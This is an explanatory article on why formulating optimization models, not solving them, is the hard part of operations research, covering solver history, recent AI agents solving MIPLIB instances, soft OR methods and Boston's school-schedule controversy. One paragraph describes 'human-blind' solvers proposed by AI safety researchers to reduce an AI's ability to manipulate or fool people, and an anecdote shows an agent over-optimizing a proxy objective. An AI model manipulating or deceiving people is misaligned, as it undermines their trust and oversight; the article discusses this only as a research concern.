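# Problem formulation as the human bottleneck in operations research and mathematical optimization

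## What an optimization model contains and who supplies each part

Operations research uses mathematical models to help organizations make practical decisions, such as which depots a delivery company should open or how a hospital should staff a ward. Its main tool is mathematical optimization. An analyst describes the decision as a set of unknown quantities, the restrictions on them and a measure of how good each outcome is, and a computer program searches for the best values. The best-known method came out of military planning in the 1940s. By the late 1960s, companies and public bodies were using its descendants for large one-off decisions, such as relocating Philips Petroleum's European factories and choosing which mines the British National Coal Board should close (Bixby, 2012, *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*).

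The programs that search for solutions have become enormously faster since then, and practitioners often say the remaining difficulty is turning a messy situation into the right mathematics. Fourer, Gay and Kernighan (2003) write in *Production Models* that in any real situation, a correct model and accurate data are by far the hardest things to produce, while solving takes only the software and enough computing power. They designed AMPL, a language for writing optimization models, so they had a stake in the answer. To judge their claim, one needs to know what the parts of a model are and where each comes from.

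### Variables, objective, constraints and data

The term "programming" in this field is older than its computer sense. By 1940, according to AMPL's *Introduction*, it already meant the planning of activities in large organizations. Planners found that they could represent the level of each activity as a variable and the restrictions on a plan as equations or inequalities. But restrictions alone described the problem poorly, because too few allowed many bad plans, while too many ruled out the good plans or left no plan at all. Planners solved this by adding an objective, a function of the variables such as cost or profit that ranks the plans satisfying the restrictions.

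An optimization model has decision variables (the quantities someone is free to set), an objective to minimize or maximize, constraints that every acceptable solution must satisfy, and parameters (numbers taken as given, such as a cost, a demand or a capacity). A model with all its parameters filled in is an instance. A solver is software that takes an instance and returns an optimal or near-optimal solution, or reports that none exists. The modeler builds the model, and the planner receives the recommendation and may act on it or change it.

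Fourer and colleagues begin with an imaginary steel mill that has 40 hours of rolling time next week. An hour yields 200 tons of bands or 140 tons of coils. Bands earn 25 dollars a ton and coils 30, and current orders limit production to 6,000 tons of bands and 4,000 of coils. The modeler chooses the tonnages $X_B$ and $X_C$ to maximize $25X_B + 30X_C$ subject to $X_B/200 + X_C/140 \le 40$ and the two order limits. An hour of mill time earns 5,000 dollars on bands and 4,200 on coils, even though coils earn more per ton. The best plan therefore makes all 6,000 tons of bands, which takes 30 hours, and uses the other ten hours to make 1,400 tons of coils, for a profit of 192,000 dollars.

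The model must also state that production cannot be negative, which nobody at the mill would think to mention. If orders for bands reached 10,000 tons, a solver without this constraint would return 10,000 tons of bands and minus 1,400 tons of coils, because each hour subtracted from coils, even below zero, loses 4,200 dollars and frees an hour for bands worth 5,000. The profit from this impossible plan would be 208,000 dollars, compared with 200,000 for the best possible one.

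The mill problem is a linear program (LP). Its objective and constraints are linear, meaning they add up variables multiplied by fixed numbers, and its variables may take fractional values. Fractions do little harm when the quantities are large. Laporte (2023) points out in *A seminal contribution of Ailsa Land and Alison Doig Harcourt* that 1,000.3 barrels of oil is about the same as 1,000, but a plan that calls for 4.3 tankers may not work with four. A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Often those variables can only be 0 or 1 and stand for yes-or-no decisions, where rounding makes no sense.

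### Two depots and four customers

Suppose, for example, that a delivery company has two possible depots, A and B, which cost 100 each to open. Four customers need one delivery each. Customers 1 and 2 are near A, and customers 3 and 4 are near B. A delivery costs 10 from the nearer depot and 40 from the other. All costs cover the same period.

| | Cost to open | Customer 1 | Customer 2 | Customer 3 | Customer 4 |
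|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot A | 100 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Depot B | 100 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

Let $x_j$ equal 1 if depot $j$ opens and 0 if it stays closed, and let $y_{ij}$ be the share of customer $i$'s delivery that comes from depot $j$. With $f_j$ for the cost of opening depot $j$ and $c_{ij}$ for the cost of delivering from it to customer $i$, the model is

$$\text{minimize} \quad \sum_{j} f_j x_j + \sum_{i}\sum_{j} c_{ij}\, y_{ij}$$

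$$\text{subject to} \quad y_{iA} + y_{iB} = 1 \ \text{ for each customer } i,$$

$$y_{ij} \le x_j \ \text{ for each customer } i \text{ and depot } j,$$

$$x_j \in \{0,1\}, \quad y_{ij} \ge 0.$$

The equations ensure that every customer receives a full delivery. The inequalities $y_{ij} \le x_j$ rule out deliveries from a closed depot. The shares can be left fractional because the nearest open depot is always the cheapest, so splitting a delivery between depots never saves money. Snyder and Shen (2019), in *Fundamentals of Supply Chain Theory*, treat the general version, with any number of sites and customers, as the uncapacitated fixed-charge location problem ("uncapacitated" means that a depot can handle any volume).

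Opening neither depot leaves the customers without deliveries. Opening only A costs 200, made up of 100 for the depot, 20 for the two near deliveries and 80 for the two far ones. Opening only B also costs 200. Opening both costs 240, made up of 200 for the depots and 40 for four near deliveries. The second depot saves 30 on each of two deliveries but costs 100 to open, so opening only one is cheaper.

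Listing the combinations works for two depots, but fifty candidate sites would give $2^{50}$ of them, more than a million billion, so solvers use a method called branch and bound instead. The solver first drops the whole-number requirement, which gives the LP relaxation. The relaxation allows every whole-number plan as well as fractional ones, so its lowest cost is a lower bound on the true lowest cost. If the relaxed solution happens to be whole, the solver stops. Otherwise, it picks a variable with a fractional value and splits the problem into two branches. In *Mixed Integer Programming (MIP)*, a walk-through by the solver company Gurobi, that value is 5.7, so the variable is at most 5 in one branch and at least 6 in the other. The solver solves the relaxation of each branch, splits again where necessary, and keeps the best whole-number solution so far. It discards any branch whose bound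 is no better than that solution, because the branch cannot contain an improvement. For the depots, the relaxation also has an optimum of 200, so the solver can stop as soon as it finds the plan with A alone. A looser but equivalent way of writing the constraints would give a weaker bound.

Running such a search once took human judgment too. The economists Harry Markowitz and Alan Manne set out its ingredients in 1957, but they described an approach that varied with "the judgment of the user" (quoted in Cook, 2012, *Markowitz and Manne + Eastman + Land and Doig = Branch and Bound*). Three years later Ailsa Land and Alison Doig, who had started from a planning problem at British Petroleum, published a fully automatic version, though they had to run it by hand on desk calculators. Laporte writes that the two most popular commercial solvers are still based on it.

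### What the depot model leaves out

The answer of 200 is correct for the model, but whether it is correct for the company depends on facts that are not in the table. Serving everyone from A means two long trips, and the model does not limit drivers' hours, so the cheap plan may keep a driver on the road past the end of a shift. Suppose also that customer 3 refuses afternoon delivery. If vans from A make the near stops first and reach the other side of town after lunch, the plan fails for that customer, and the more expensive plan with two depots may be the right one. A and B also tie on cost, so the reason for choosing one over the other, perhaps the staff's commute, has to come from outside the model.

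The transport manager would know the drivers' hours from contracts and rotas. Customer 3 and any driver it has turned away know about the refusal, but an analyst at head office with a table of costs most likely does not.

Real delivery companies face both kinds of gap. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers completed in five American metropolitan areas in 2018. The average training route carried about 239 packages, and about 19 of them had a customer time window in the data, which a modeler can turn directly into a constraint. The data had no field for what experienced drivers had learned about convenience and safety, so Amazon asked contestants to infer it by predicting the order in which those drivers would visit the stops on routes the contestants' software had never seen. *Learning from Drivers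 to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (2022) describes one entry, which learned a probability model from past routes and combined it with conventional route solvers. A modeler can therefore sometimes get this kind of knowledge from records and may not need to interview anyone.

Records of what drivers do, however, reflect inefficiency as well as local knowledge. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, grant that couriers may know to avoid school streets in the morning, or to reach an office when people are in. But in their data on 1.4 million deliveries in Shanghai, proximity was the strongest influence on a courier's choice of next stop, and the predicted travel time of the couriers' routes was a median of 54% above the computed optimum. That figure probably overstates the waste, because it counts a detour to catch a recipient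 at home only as lost time, but the gap is still large. A modeler who turned every driver habit into a constraint would preserve much of this inefficiency, and separating it from the local knowledge takes someone who understands why the drivers do what they do.

### Four jobs under one name

"Formulation" means both a mathematical statement of a decision problem and the work of producing it. That work consists of four jobs that require different knowledge.

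| Job | What it settles | In the depot example |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Whose problem it is, what they may decide and what counts as better | The company wants the lowest total cost, may open A, B or both, and must serve all four customers |
| Choosing a structure | Which variables and constraints represent the problem | Yes-or-no variables for depots, shares for deliveries, no delivery from a closed depot |
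| Encoding | How to write the model so that a solver can read it | A file in AMPL, or a program that calls the solver |
| Supplying the numbers | The value of each parameter | 100 to open a depot, 10 for a near delivery, 40 for a far one |

Textbooks disagree about how hard formulation is, partly because they treat these jobs as one. Snyder and Shen remark that facility location problems are often easy to state and formulate but difficult to solve, which is close to the opposite of what Fourer and colleagues say. But Snyder and Shen's chapter starts from a problem that is already framed, with one product, no capacity limits, and cost as the measure. They describe five ways to obtain the distances used for transport costs, then assume that the costs are "given to us already". The easy part is choosing a structure, because Manne and Michel Balinski published very similar formulations in the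 mid-1960s. McCarl and Spreen (2020), in a textbook chapter on building such models, see considerable room for judgment in the data as well as in the variables and constraints. The depot example supports their point about data, since opening both depots becomes the cheaper plan if a far delivery really costs more than 60, and nothing in the algebra would show that 40 was a bad estimate.

Recent work on language models divides the process differently. *Large Language Models for Operations Research* (2026), a survey, uses "model formulation" for turning a written problem description into mathematics. By that point someone has already decided what the description should contain, so success at the task is evidence about structure and encoding but provides little evidence about framing. *Text2Model* (2026) attributes the difficulty to a division of knowledge between people, because those who understand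 their own field deeply often lack the knowledge that formal modeling requires. *VeriSimpl* (2026) separates the operations research expertise needed to state constraints and objectives from the programming expertise needed to code them for a particular solver. It also warns that generated code may run without errors and still represent the wrong problem.

A poor choice of structure can also slow the solver without making the answer wrong. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (2026) describes a case in which a language model's formulation took about 178 times as much solver time as an expert's. The language model used yes-or-no variables for the interactions between decisions, while the expert found a way to use continuous ones. One case cannot show how common such gaps are, but it shows that a test of only the final answer can miss a large difference in skill.

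People may therefore be the bottleneck in one of these jobs but not in another. Modeling languages have already shifted encoding from people to computers. AMPL's *Introduction* describes this work, converting a problem from the form modelers understand to the form algorithms use, as time-consuming, costly and often error-prone. But modeling languages don't determine whether the company should minimize cost in the first place. Similarly, a firm could have perfect automatic records of what every delivery costs and still not agree on whether customers' waiting time matters.

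A human-blind solver is an AI system designed to contain no model of what people want, believe, approve of or do, and to receive only formal problem statements. Some AI safety researchers hope these restrictions would make it less able to manipulate or fool people. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an essay that calls for more research on AI without such models, accepts that people, or other systems that do not model people, would first have to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones that make no reference to humans. Modelers in operations research have decades of experience with similar work.

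## Is solving still the hard part?

Fourer and colleagues' claim that solving takes only software and enough computing power would have made little sense in 1947. That year George Dantzig, a mathematician with the US Air Force, proposed the simplex method for linear programs. The plans that satisfy a linear program's constraints form a many-sided solid, and the method moves along its edges from corner to corner until no neighboring corner is better. The first sizeable test was to find the cheapest diet that met a list of nutritional requirements. Bixby (2015) reports in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* that the problem had 9 constraints and 77 variables and took 120 person-days to solve. Bixby's earlier history gives 21 constraints but the same number of days. Six years later a team at the RAND Corporation solved a version of the same problem in about eight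 hours, a good part of which went to feeding cards into a machine by hand.

### How much faster solvers have become

Robert Bixby, who developed the commercial solver CPLEX and later ran its rival Gurobi, produced the best-known measurements of how much faster solvers became. In one test, three versions of CPLEX solved the same production-planning linear program, with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables, on the same computer. The 1988 version took 29.8 days, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds. All three used Dantzig's simplex method, so the whole gain came from better ways of carrying it out.

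Bixby found that, on a larger set of LPs, software became about 3,300 times faster between 1988 and 2004, while computers became about 1,600 times faster. He counted only the fastest of three algorithms for each model, a choice he admits is debatable.

For MILPs, Bixby ran 1,892 real models from companies and universities on twelve successive versions of CPLEX, using identical machines and a limit of 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. For each pair of consecutive versions, he averaged the ratio of their solution times over every model that at least one of them could solve. Multiplying these averages gave a speed-up of more than 29,000 times from software alone. A single release in 1998 accounts for a factor of ten, because its developers built in some thirty years of published theory that commercial solvers had ignored. Adding Gurobi's versions up to 2015 brings the total to over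 1.1 million times, or a speed-up of about 1.8 times per year.

That total comes from a chain of small comparisons, not a direct test of the oldest program against the newest. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which compares progress in AI with these figures, points out that the head of a solver company had an incentive to show large gains. But it adds that the time limit understates the gains, because an old version that would have needed a month on some model enters the average as if it had needed eight hours.

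The worry about incentives is real in this industry. In *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, slides he updated in March 2026, Mittelmann (2019) recounts how Gurobi used 99 of the 240 instances in a new benchmark to advertise itself as 2.69 times as fast as CPLEX and 5.51 times as fast as Xpress. Gurobi apologized before the conference ended, and the owners of the other two solvers had their results removed from Mittelmann's public comparisons.

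*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared solvers from the beginning and end of that period and found much smaller factors.

| Comparison | Period | Software | Hardware | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP (Bixby) | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1,600 | 5,280,000 |
| MILP (Bixby) | 1991–2015 | over 1,100,000 | not included | not included |
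| LP (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | about 9 | about 20 | about 180 |
| MILP (Koch and colleagues) | 2001–2020 | about 50 | about 20 | about 1,000 |

A factor of 1,000 turns a run of eleven and a half days into one of about 17 minutes. The dates explain part of the difference from Bixby's figures. Koch and colleagues start after the jump of 1998, and Bixby, writing in 2012, saw essentially no improvement in the standard LP algorithms after 2004. The speed-ups in Koch and colleagues' study also vary greatly between instances, and they think their averages considerably understate the progress. For many instances that now take seconds, the old programs could not finish in any reasonable time, so no speed-up can be calculated.

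For a modeler, it matters more whether the model finishes at all. In 2015 Bixby reported on 3,550 MILPs in Gurobi's own library. With default settings and the same eight-hour limit, the solver proved an optimal solution for 75% of them and found some whole-number solution for another 22%. In Mittelmann's latest run on MIPLIB 2017, a public library of test instances, the best solver listed finished 219 of the 240 in the benchmark set, and the best open-source one finished 162. (CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress were not in that run.)

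### AI systems as solvers

Language models have begun to take over some of the solver developers' work. In *Agentic MIP Research*, Xu, Zhou and Pokutta (2026) had agents write new components for SCIP, an open-source solver, and test them on real instances. The components recognize a familiar pattern in the constraints and use it to narrow the range of values a variable can take. With the new components, SCIP solved five more MIPLIB instances, whereas the upgrade from version 9 to version 10 had added two.

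A language model can also design the whole method. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (Baek, 2026) tested this on inventory control (how much to reorder and when), queueing (which waiting job a server should take next) and assortment (which products to offer). In one version, the model was given a single instance with all its numbers and returned a solution. In the other, it was given only a description of the problem class and rough ranges for the parameters, and had to write an algorithm that would solve every instance in the class within 30 seconds each. Baek wrote one prompt per task, gave no hints and did no tuning.

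The comparison was demanding because Baek used the best published method for each instance, including exact solutions where they existed. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was on average within 0.1% of that method or better in all ten problem classes. Models released less than eight months earlier did much worse. Sol's algorithms mostly adapt and tune known ideas, so the results don't show how it would do on a type of problem with no literature. It also did substantially worse when Baek asked for one algorithm to cover all the queueing networks instead of one for each type, so someone still had to decide how to divide problems into classes.

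Instances that conventional solvers could not solve are now being solved too. MIPLIB labels an instance "open" when nobody has proved an optimal solution for it. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) picked ten open instances and gave each to a single agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with instructions to design a specialized algorithm and prove the best bounds it could. Runs averaged about 30 minutes across these instances and his tests on other kinds of optimization problem.

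Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) reports results on five MIPLIB instances. The agent proved optimality on three of them, in 11, 20 and 34 minutes. One of the three was a packing problem. Gurobi had found its best known solution in 2019, after about 11 hours on 48 processing threads, but nobody had been able to prove it optimal. Another was a vehicle-routing problem with 393,800 variables. The agent improved both the solution and the bound on the fourth instance and made no progress on the fifth in 150 minutes. According to Rybin, Anthropic had reported similar results on MIPLIB two weeks earlier, using 300 agents running its model Claude Fable 5.2.

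Rybin concludes that one such agent outperforms all human-designed software within 30 to 60 minutes. Radar Digital's listed results fit this claim on three of the five instances, but the improvement on a fourth took 150 minutes. Rybin chose problems that were still open after years of work on conventional solvers, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would also beat Gurobi on the ordinary models that Gurobi solves in seconds. The agents could search the internet, and the literature already contained an optimal solution for a few of the problems. They also used ordinary LP solvers for parts of the work.

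None of this work tests formulation. Baek deliberately left it out and gave exact values for every parameter in the prompt. Rybin's agents received a file that already contained the objective and constraints.

One of Rybin's side experiments shows why that matters. He gave the agent an image-recognition network with 4.6 million parameters and asked it to minimize a standard measure of error on the training images, plus a small penalty on large parameters. The agent lowered this objective, and the network classified every training image correctly, but it was right on only about 70% of new images, compared with 85% for a baseline. A different penalty did not help. People who train such networks want accuracy on new images, and the objective is only a proxy for that. It happens to be a decent proxy under ordinary training methods, but it was a poor one under the agent's stronger optimization.

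### A new theorem about linear programming

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for LPs, which answers one of the oldest theoretical questions in the field (Kalai 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*). An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the instance. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that LPs can be solved in polynomial time, but the number of arithmetic steps in his algorithm also rises with the number of digits in the data. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the polynomial limit on arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

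This may not make any solver faster. A polynomial bound limits how fast the worst-case running time grows, but a method can meet that bound and still be slow on the instances people actually have. Practitioners quickly abandoned Khachiyan's algorithm and stayed with the simplex method, which had no such guarantee. Solvers also normally store numbers to a fixed precision of about 16 digits, so a bound that no longer depends on the number of digits makes little difference to them. Theory does sometimes lead to faster solvers, however. A second polynomial algorithm, which Narendra Karmarkar published in 1984, led to the "barrier" methods that Bixby found were increasingly often the fastest on large LPs.

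The same day, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a reasonably short path of edges always connects any two corners of a many-sided solid. The textbook simplex method walks along such edges, so it cannot run in polynomial time on every LP. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, considers the practical relevance limited. The smallest counterexample has $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions, and real simplex programs differ from the textbook method. Among other changes, they shift the constraints very slightly, and Huiberts and coauthors had already proved that a simplex method with such shifts runs in polynomial time.

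### What modelers say takes the effort

If solving is mostly quick, the effort in a project should lie elsewhere. In *It Was a Magical Box*, Lawless, Schoeffer and Udell (2025) interviewed 15 people who build optimization models in logistics, healthcare, defense, education and other fields. Each described one or two real projects from conception to deployment, drew the process as a diagram and pointed out the bottlenecks.

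The researchers used these accounts to put together a six-stage workflow: problem elicitation, data processing, model development, implementation, validation and deployment. Running the solver is not a separate stage. The interviewees constantly went back and forth between stages. Clients' first descriptions were often vague and sometimes contradictory, and the knowledge needed to fix them was spread across business staff, technical staff and people who dealt with customers. One modeler described formulating a problem, showing the client a solution and then coming back to ask "what's really your goal?" Another, a consultant, said some clients who ask for optimization only need to change a business process. A third found the data scattered across layers of old computer systems.

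This supports Fourer and colleagues, but not very strongly. The sample was only 15 people, six of them PhD students, and the researchers found six of the participants through personal connections. The interviews averaged 44 minutes and relied on memory. No one timed the stages, so we can't tell from these accounts what share of a project's hours or failures belongs to each. Modelers may also overrate the part of the work that only they can do, much as a solver company may overrate speed.

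The eligibility rule is a subtler problem because it required everyone to have completed at least one real project. Someone whose only model never solved in time, and whose employer then gave up, would not have qualified. Published case histories have the same weakness, since companies seldom write up projects they abandoned. This kind of evidence therefore describes the work that remains once solving succeeds, and probably undercounts the cases where solving failed.

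### Models that still take too long

Those cases exist, and problem size is a poor predictor of them. ojAlgo's *MIP Benchmark* (2026) describes an attempt to find easy test instances for a Java solver. Its developers collected 148 MILPs with at most 1,000 variables and 1,000 constraints, tiny by current standards, and tried several solvers on them, including some commercial ones. No solver solved all 148, and each solved some that others failed on.

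At the other extreme, some LPs are enormous. Mittelmann ran four LP solvers on one of Nvidia's fastest processors, the B200, and none of them solved a shipping model with 208 million variables. Two solved a supply-chain model with 201 million variables, in about 12 and 77 minutes. Between these extremes, Bixby describes a scheduling model with about 183,000 variables whose LP relaxation alone took 18 hours. The full search ran for 92 days and ended with a solution that could still have been as much as 3.7% from the best one. He estimates that slow LPs prevent roughly 2% of real MILPs from being solved.

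Some failures that look like slow solving are faults in the model. Bixby's example is a customer's model with only 44 constraints and 51 variables, on which the solver examined 32 million branches in 1.4 days without improving either its solution or its bound. He reduced the trouble to a toy problem: maximize $x + y$ subject to $2x + 2y \le 1$, where $x$ and $y$ are whole numbers with no upper or lower limit. The answer is 0, since $x + y$ must be a whole number no greater than ½. But the LP relaxation gives ½, and each time the solver restricts one variable, it finds another solution worth ½ by moving the other further out, so the search never ends. Sensible limits on the variables would have stopped it, and so would some of the automatic clean-up that solvers do before they start.

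Slow solving also affects what modelers try to model. Lawless and colleagues note that many real problems are too large to solve exactly, so practitioners may, for example, solve each region separately or assign each store to the closest warehouse with room. A plan that treats regions separately can't move spare capacity from one to another. Anyone who reads only the finished model could mistake this restriction for a fact about the company, when the modeler added it to save computing time.

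Bixby describes a case where faster software later made a compromise of this kind unnecessary. A company wanted a weekly schedule for one production facility, its trucks and its wholesalers, with as little stock as possible left at the end of each day. Once the model included the rules for grouping production runs and the minimum loads for trucks, the solver couldn't find good solutions. The modelers talked to the people who did the scheduling by hand and learned that they always began by deciding what to produce. So the modelers used a rule of thumb to make that decision, fixed the result and let the solver work out the rest. This reduced model took nearly an hour to solve with the 1997 version of CPLEX and 0.63 seconds with the 2007 version.

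By then the solver could also handle the original model, in 100 seconds, and its solution was 20% better. The schedulers had decided production first because the whole problem was too big to think about at once. The company no longer needed to work that way, but it still needed the rules about production runs and truckloads, which had to come from people who knew the business.

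## Settling what the problem is before any mathematics

Operations researchers often tell a story about slow elevators. Tenants of a large office building complained about the wait, so management hired consulting engineers. The engineers measured the average waiting time, agreed that it was too long, and considered adding elevators, buying faster ones and controlling them by computer. They found none of these options satisfactory and declared the problem unsolvable. Then someone suggested that people were mostly bored. Management put up mirrors where people waited, and the complaints stopped.

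This is an anecdote, and its details vary between tellings. *Ackoff's lift and Rory Sutherland's fantasy…* (2020) repeats a version that the operations researcher Russell Ackoff apparently used in several publications. The Durango Herald's *What you hate about waiting in line isn't the wait at all* sets it in 1950s Manhattan and credits one of the building's employees. A reply to Pål GD's question *Do mirrors decrease perceived waiting time* traces it to a 1979 paper about an unnamed hotel group. None of the three names the building.

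Whether or not the story is true, it illustrates a mistake in formulating an optimization model. The consultants took average waiting time as the objective and the number, speed and control of the elevators as the variables, when the building needed fewer complaints. A faster solver would not have helped, because mirrors were not among the variables and would not have shortened the wait anyway.

A problem description can also simply be incomplete. *The First Step of Decision Making* (She, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a production planner who reports a factory's regular capacity but forgets the overtime already scheduled. The model then recommends outsourcing orders that the factory could have filled itself. A good question from the modeler would fix this. The tenants, though, had described their situation accurately, and asking them for more precise waiting times would only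 have confirmed the wrong objective.

### Ackoff's attack on his own profession

Ackoff, an early president of the Operations Research Society of America, spent his career advising big corporations (INFORMS, 2010). In "The Future of Operational Research Is Past" (1979), he argued that the profession had come to define itself by its mathematical techniques and had lost interest in the problems managers actually have. In his view, managers face "messes", systems of problems that affect one another, so an analyst who cuts one problem out and optimizes it can make the others worse. He added that the best solution to a model is the best solution in reality only if the model is perfect, which no model is.

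The depot company has a small mess of connected problems. The choice of depots affects how long drivers work, which affects how many of them quit, which affects what a delivery costs, but the model took that cost as given.

Ackoff's article was a polemic, so it doesn't show how often operations researchers optimized the wrong thing. The last point also proves less than it seems to, since an imperfect model can still lead to a much better decision than using no model. But his complaint about techniques crowding out problems still had some support thirty years later, when INFORMS's *Taming Hard Problems with Soft O.R.* (2009) objected that the top American journals published only mathematical papers.

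### Three ways to structure a problem

That article argues for problem structuring methods, also known as soft operations research, which help a group work out what its problem is, mostly without numbers. One of its examples is a project in Salford, England, to write a "service specification" for children's services. Nobody agreed on what a service specification was or which services it should cover, and the agencies involved wanted different things for the future, so a modeler would have had no objective to write down.

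**Soft systems methodology** came out of industrial projects that Peter Checkland led at Lancaster University in the 1970s. A facilitator starts by interviewing people and learning what they can about the situation's history, culture and politics, and draws it all as a "rich picture". The next step is to write several root definitions, each a sentence describing a purposeful activity from one point of view, often in the form "a system to do X by means of Y in order to achieve Z". The writer uses a checklist to specify who gains or loses, who does the work, what changes, why anyone would think it worthwhile, who could stop it and what is fixed from outside.

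The facilitator turns each root definition into a conceptual model, a short list of the activities such a system would logically need and how they depend on each other. The group compares these activities with what really happens and argues about the differences. The result is a set of changes that people with different views can all accept, which may or may not include a mathematical model.

Suppose the depot company's finance director offers this root definition: "a system to deliver every order, by van from the company's depots, in order to serve all customers at the lowest total cost." This gives the original model, in which one depot is enough and the total cost is 200. The customer service manager's version is "a system to bring customers their orders when it suits them, by delivering from nearby, in order to keep their business." A natural objective here is to minimize the number of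 customers served from the far depot. Two customers are served that way if only one depot opens, and none if both do, so the best plan is now to open both, at a cost of 240.

One model can contain both views if it adds a penalty $p$ for each far delivery:

$$\text{one depot: } 200 + 2p \qquad\qquad \text{two depots: } 240$$

The second depot is worth opening if $p$ is more than 20, so the disagreement is about whether the company would pay 20 to turn a far customer into a near one. A solver can calculate this threshold, but the value of $p$ has to come from the company.

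The comparison step could also reveal that nobody at the company finds out when each customer can take a delivery, though the manager's definition requires it. That would explain why head office never heard that customer 3 refuses afternoons. Asking the customers, and sending the van to the far side of town first, might make the cheaper plan workable without changing the objective.

In **cognitive mapping**, a facilitator interviews each person alone and maps their ideas as pairs of opposites, such as "drivers stay rather than leave", with arrows showing what the person thinks causes what. Colin Eden and colleagues based the method on a psychological theory about the contrasts people use to make sense of the world. In the broader approach, SODA (Strategic Options Development and Analysis), the facilitator then merges the individual maps, and the group uses the combined map in a workshop to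 agree on goals and actions.

At the depot company, the finance director's map might link "one depot rather than two" to "low costs rather than high". A driver's might link "one depot" to "long evenings on the road", and that to "drivers leave". Once the maps are merged, someone can add an arrow from "drivers leave" to "high costs", because replacing drivers is expensive. The finance director now has a reason to care about drivers' hours, and the modeler knows to include the cost of replacing drivers.

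**The strategic choice approach** is closer to ordinary modeling. John Friend and colleagues developed it in the 1960s, largely with local authorities and town planners. A group using it first lists its open decisions and marks which ones affect each other. It then writes down a few options for each decision and rules out incompatible combinations. Finally, it compares the remaining combinations on cost and whatever else matters, using rough ranges where nobody has reliable numbers.

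The group also sorts its doubts into three kinds. It handles doubts about the outside world through research, doubts about values by seeking guidance from whoever sets policy, and doubts about other people's decisions by talking to those people. It ends up with a list of what to do now, what to investigate and what to put off. The depot company might lease A now, survey its customers, and put off deciding on B until its biggest contract comes up for renewal. A modeler could translate the options and forbidden combinations almost directly into yes-or-no variables and constraints. The decision to wait would be harder to get from the original model, in which the company decides everything at once.

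### Do these methods work?

Most of the evidence for these methods comes from people who use them. INFORMS cites a survey by Mingers and Taylor in which more than 90 people had used soft systems methodology. Of these, 66% had used it more than once, and 63% rated their success as good or very good. A survey in Australia had similar results. But people who tried the method and gave up were probably less likely to answer, there was no comparison with other approaches, and Mingers coedited one of the standard guides to the field. Another team found more than 110 published papers on the method, which is evidence of its popularity among people who write papers rather than its effectiveness.

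Critics point out that the person who writes up a case is usually the person who ran the workshops, and has little reason to publish a failure. One defense, from INFORMS, is that success in a messy situation can only mean that the parties agree on what to do. That would make the participants the right judges, although a group can agree on a bad plan. Another, from Checkland, is that nobody can tackle the same situation twice. If a project goes well, another approach might have done better, and if it goes badly, the facilitator may be to blame rather than the method. This is a fair point about any single case, but it casts as much doubt on the reported successes as on the failures, and researchers could still compare many groups that use different methods. In 2013 Gerald Midgley and colleagues took a step toward such comparisons by proposing a common evaluation framework that includes a questionnaire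 for participants.

There is decent evidence that users find these methods helpful, but not much evidence that they lead to better decisions than an experienced consultant asking sensible questions. Two attempts to change school start times, neither of which used the three methods, show what can happen to a good algorithm when people disagree about its purpose.

### Boston's optimized schedule

In 2016 Boston's public schools spent $120 million busing nearly 30,000 students. Staggered start times let each bus make several trips, but they forced many high schools to open before 8 a.m., and the wealthier and whiter schools tended to get the better times. Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin of MIT won the district's 2017 contest for algorithms and then helped design new start times for the whole district.

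In a two-part essay for The Regulatory Review, the law professor Ellen Goodman describes how the district chose its goals. The district wanted later starts for high schools, fewer elementary schools finishing after 4 p.m., provision for students with special needs, lower bus costs and a fairer spread of start times. Administrators told the School Committee that these goals had taken priority over others, including "minimizing overall change in the system". Officials never settled what "fair" meant. It could mean that each racial group gets the same share of good start times, that each group faces the same amount of disruption, or that families with less flexibility get more consideration. Each definition would need a different objective.

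The algorithm did in about 30 minutes what had taken weeks, and it delivered what the district had asked for. According to the second part of Goodman's essay, *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), about 54% of students in each major racial and ethnic group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m. Previously, that was the most common slot only for white students, 39% of whom had it. The share of high schools starting after 8 would have risen from 27% to 94%.

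The School Committee approved the plan unanimously on 6 December 2017, according to Boston Magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won't Change Start Times in 2018*. Families saw the new times the next evening. The plan changed 84% of start times, and WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) counted 17 schools that would have opened at least two hours earlier. One elementary school would have finished at 1:55 p.m. instead of 4:10. A parent writing in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS Parent* calculated that the number of elementary schools starting at 7:15 would rise from 6 to 29. The Henderson School, which teaches medically fragile children alongside other students, was also assigned a 7:15 start, even though the district had promised exceptions for such schools.

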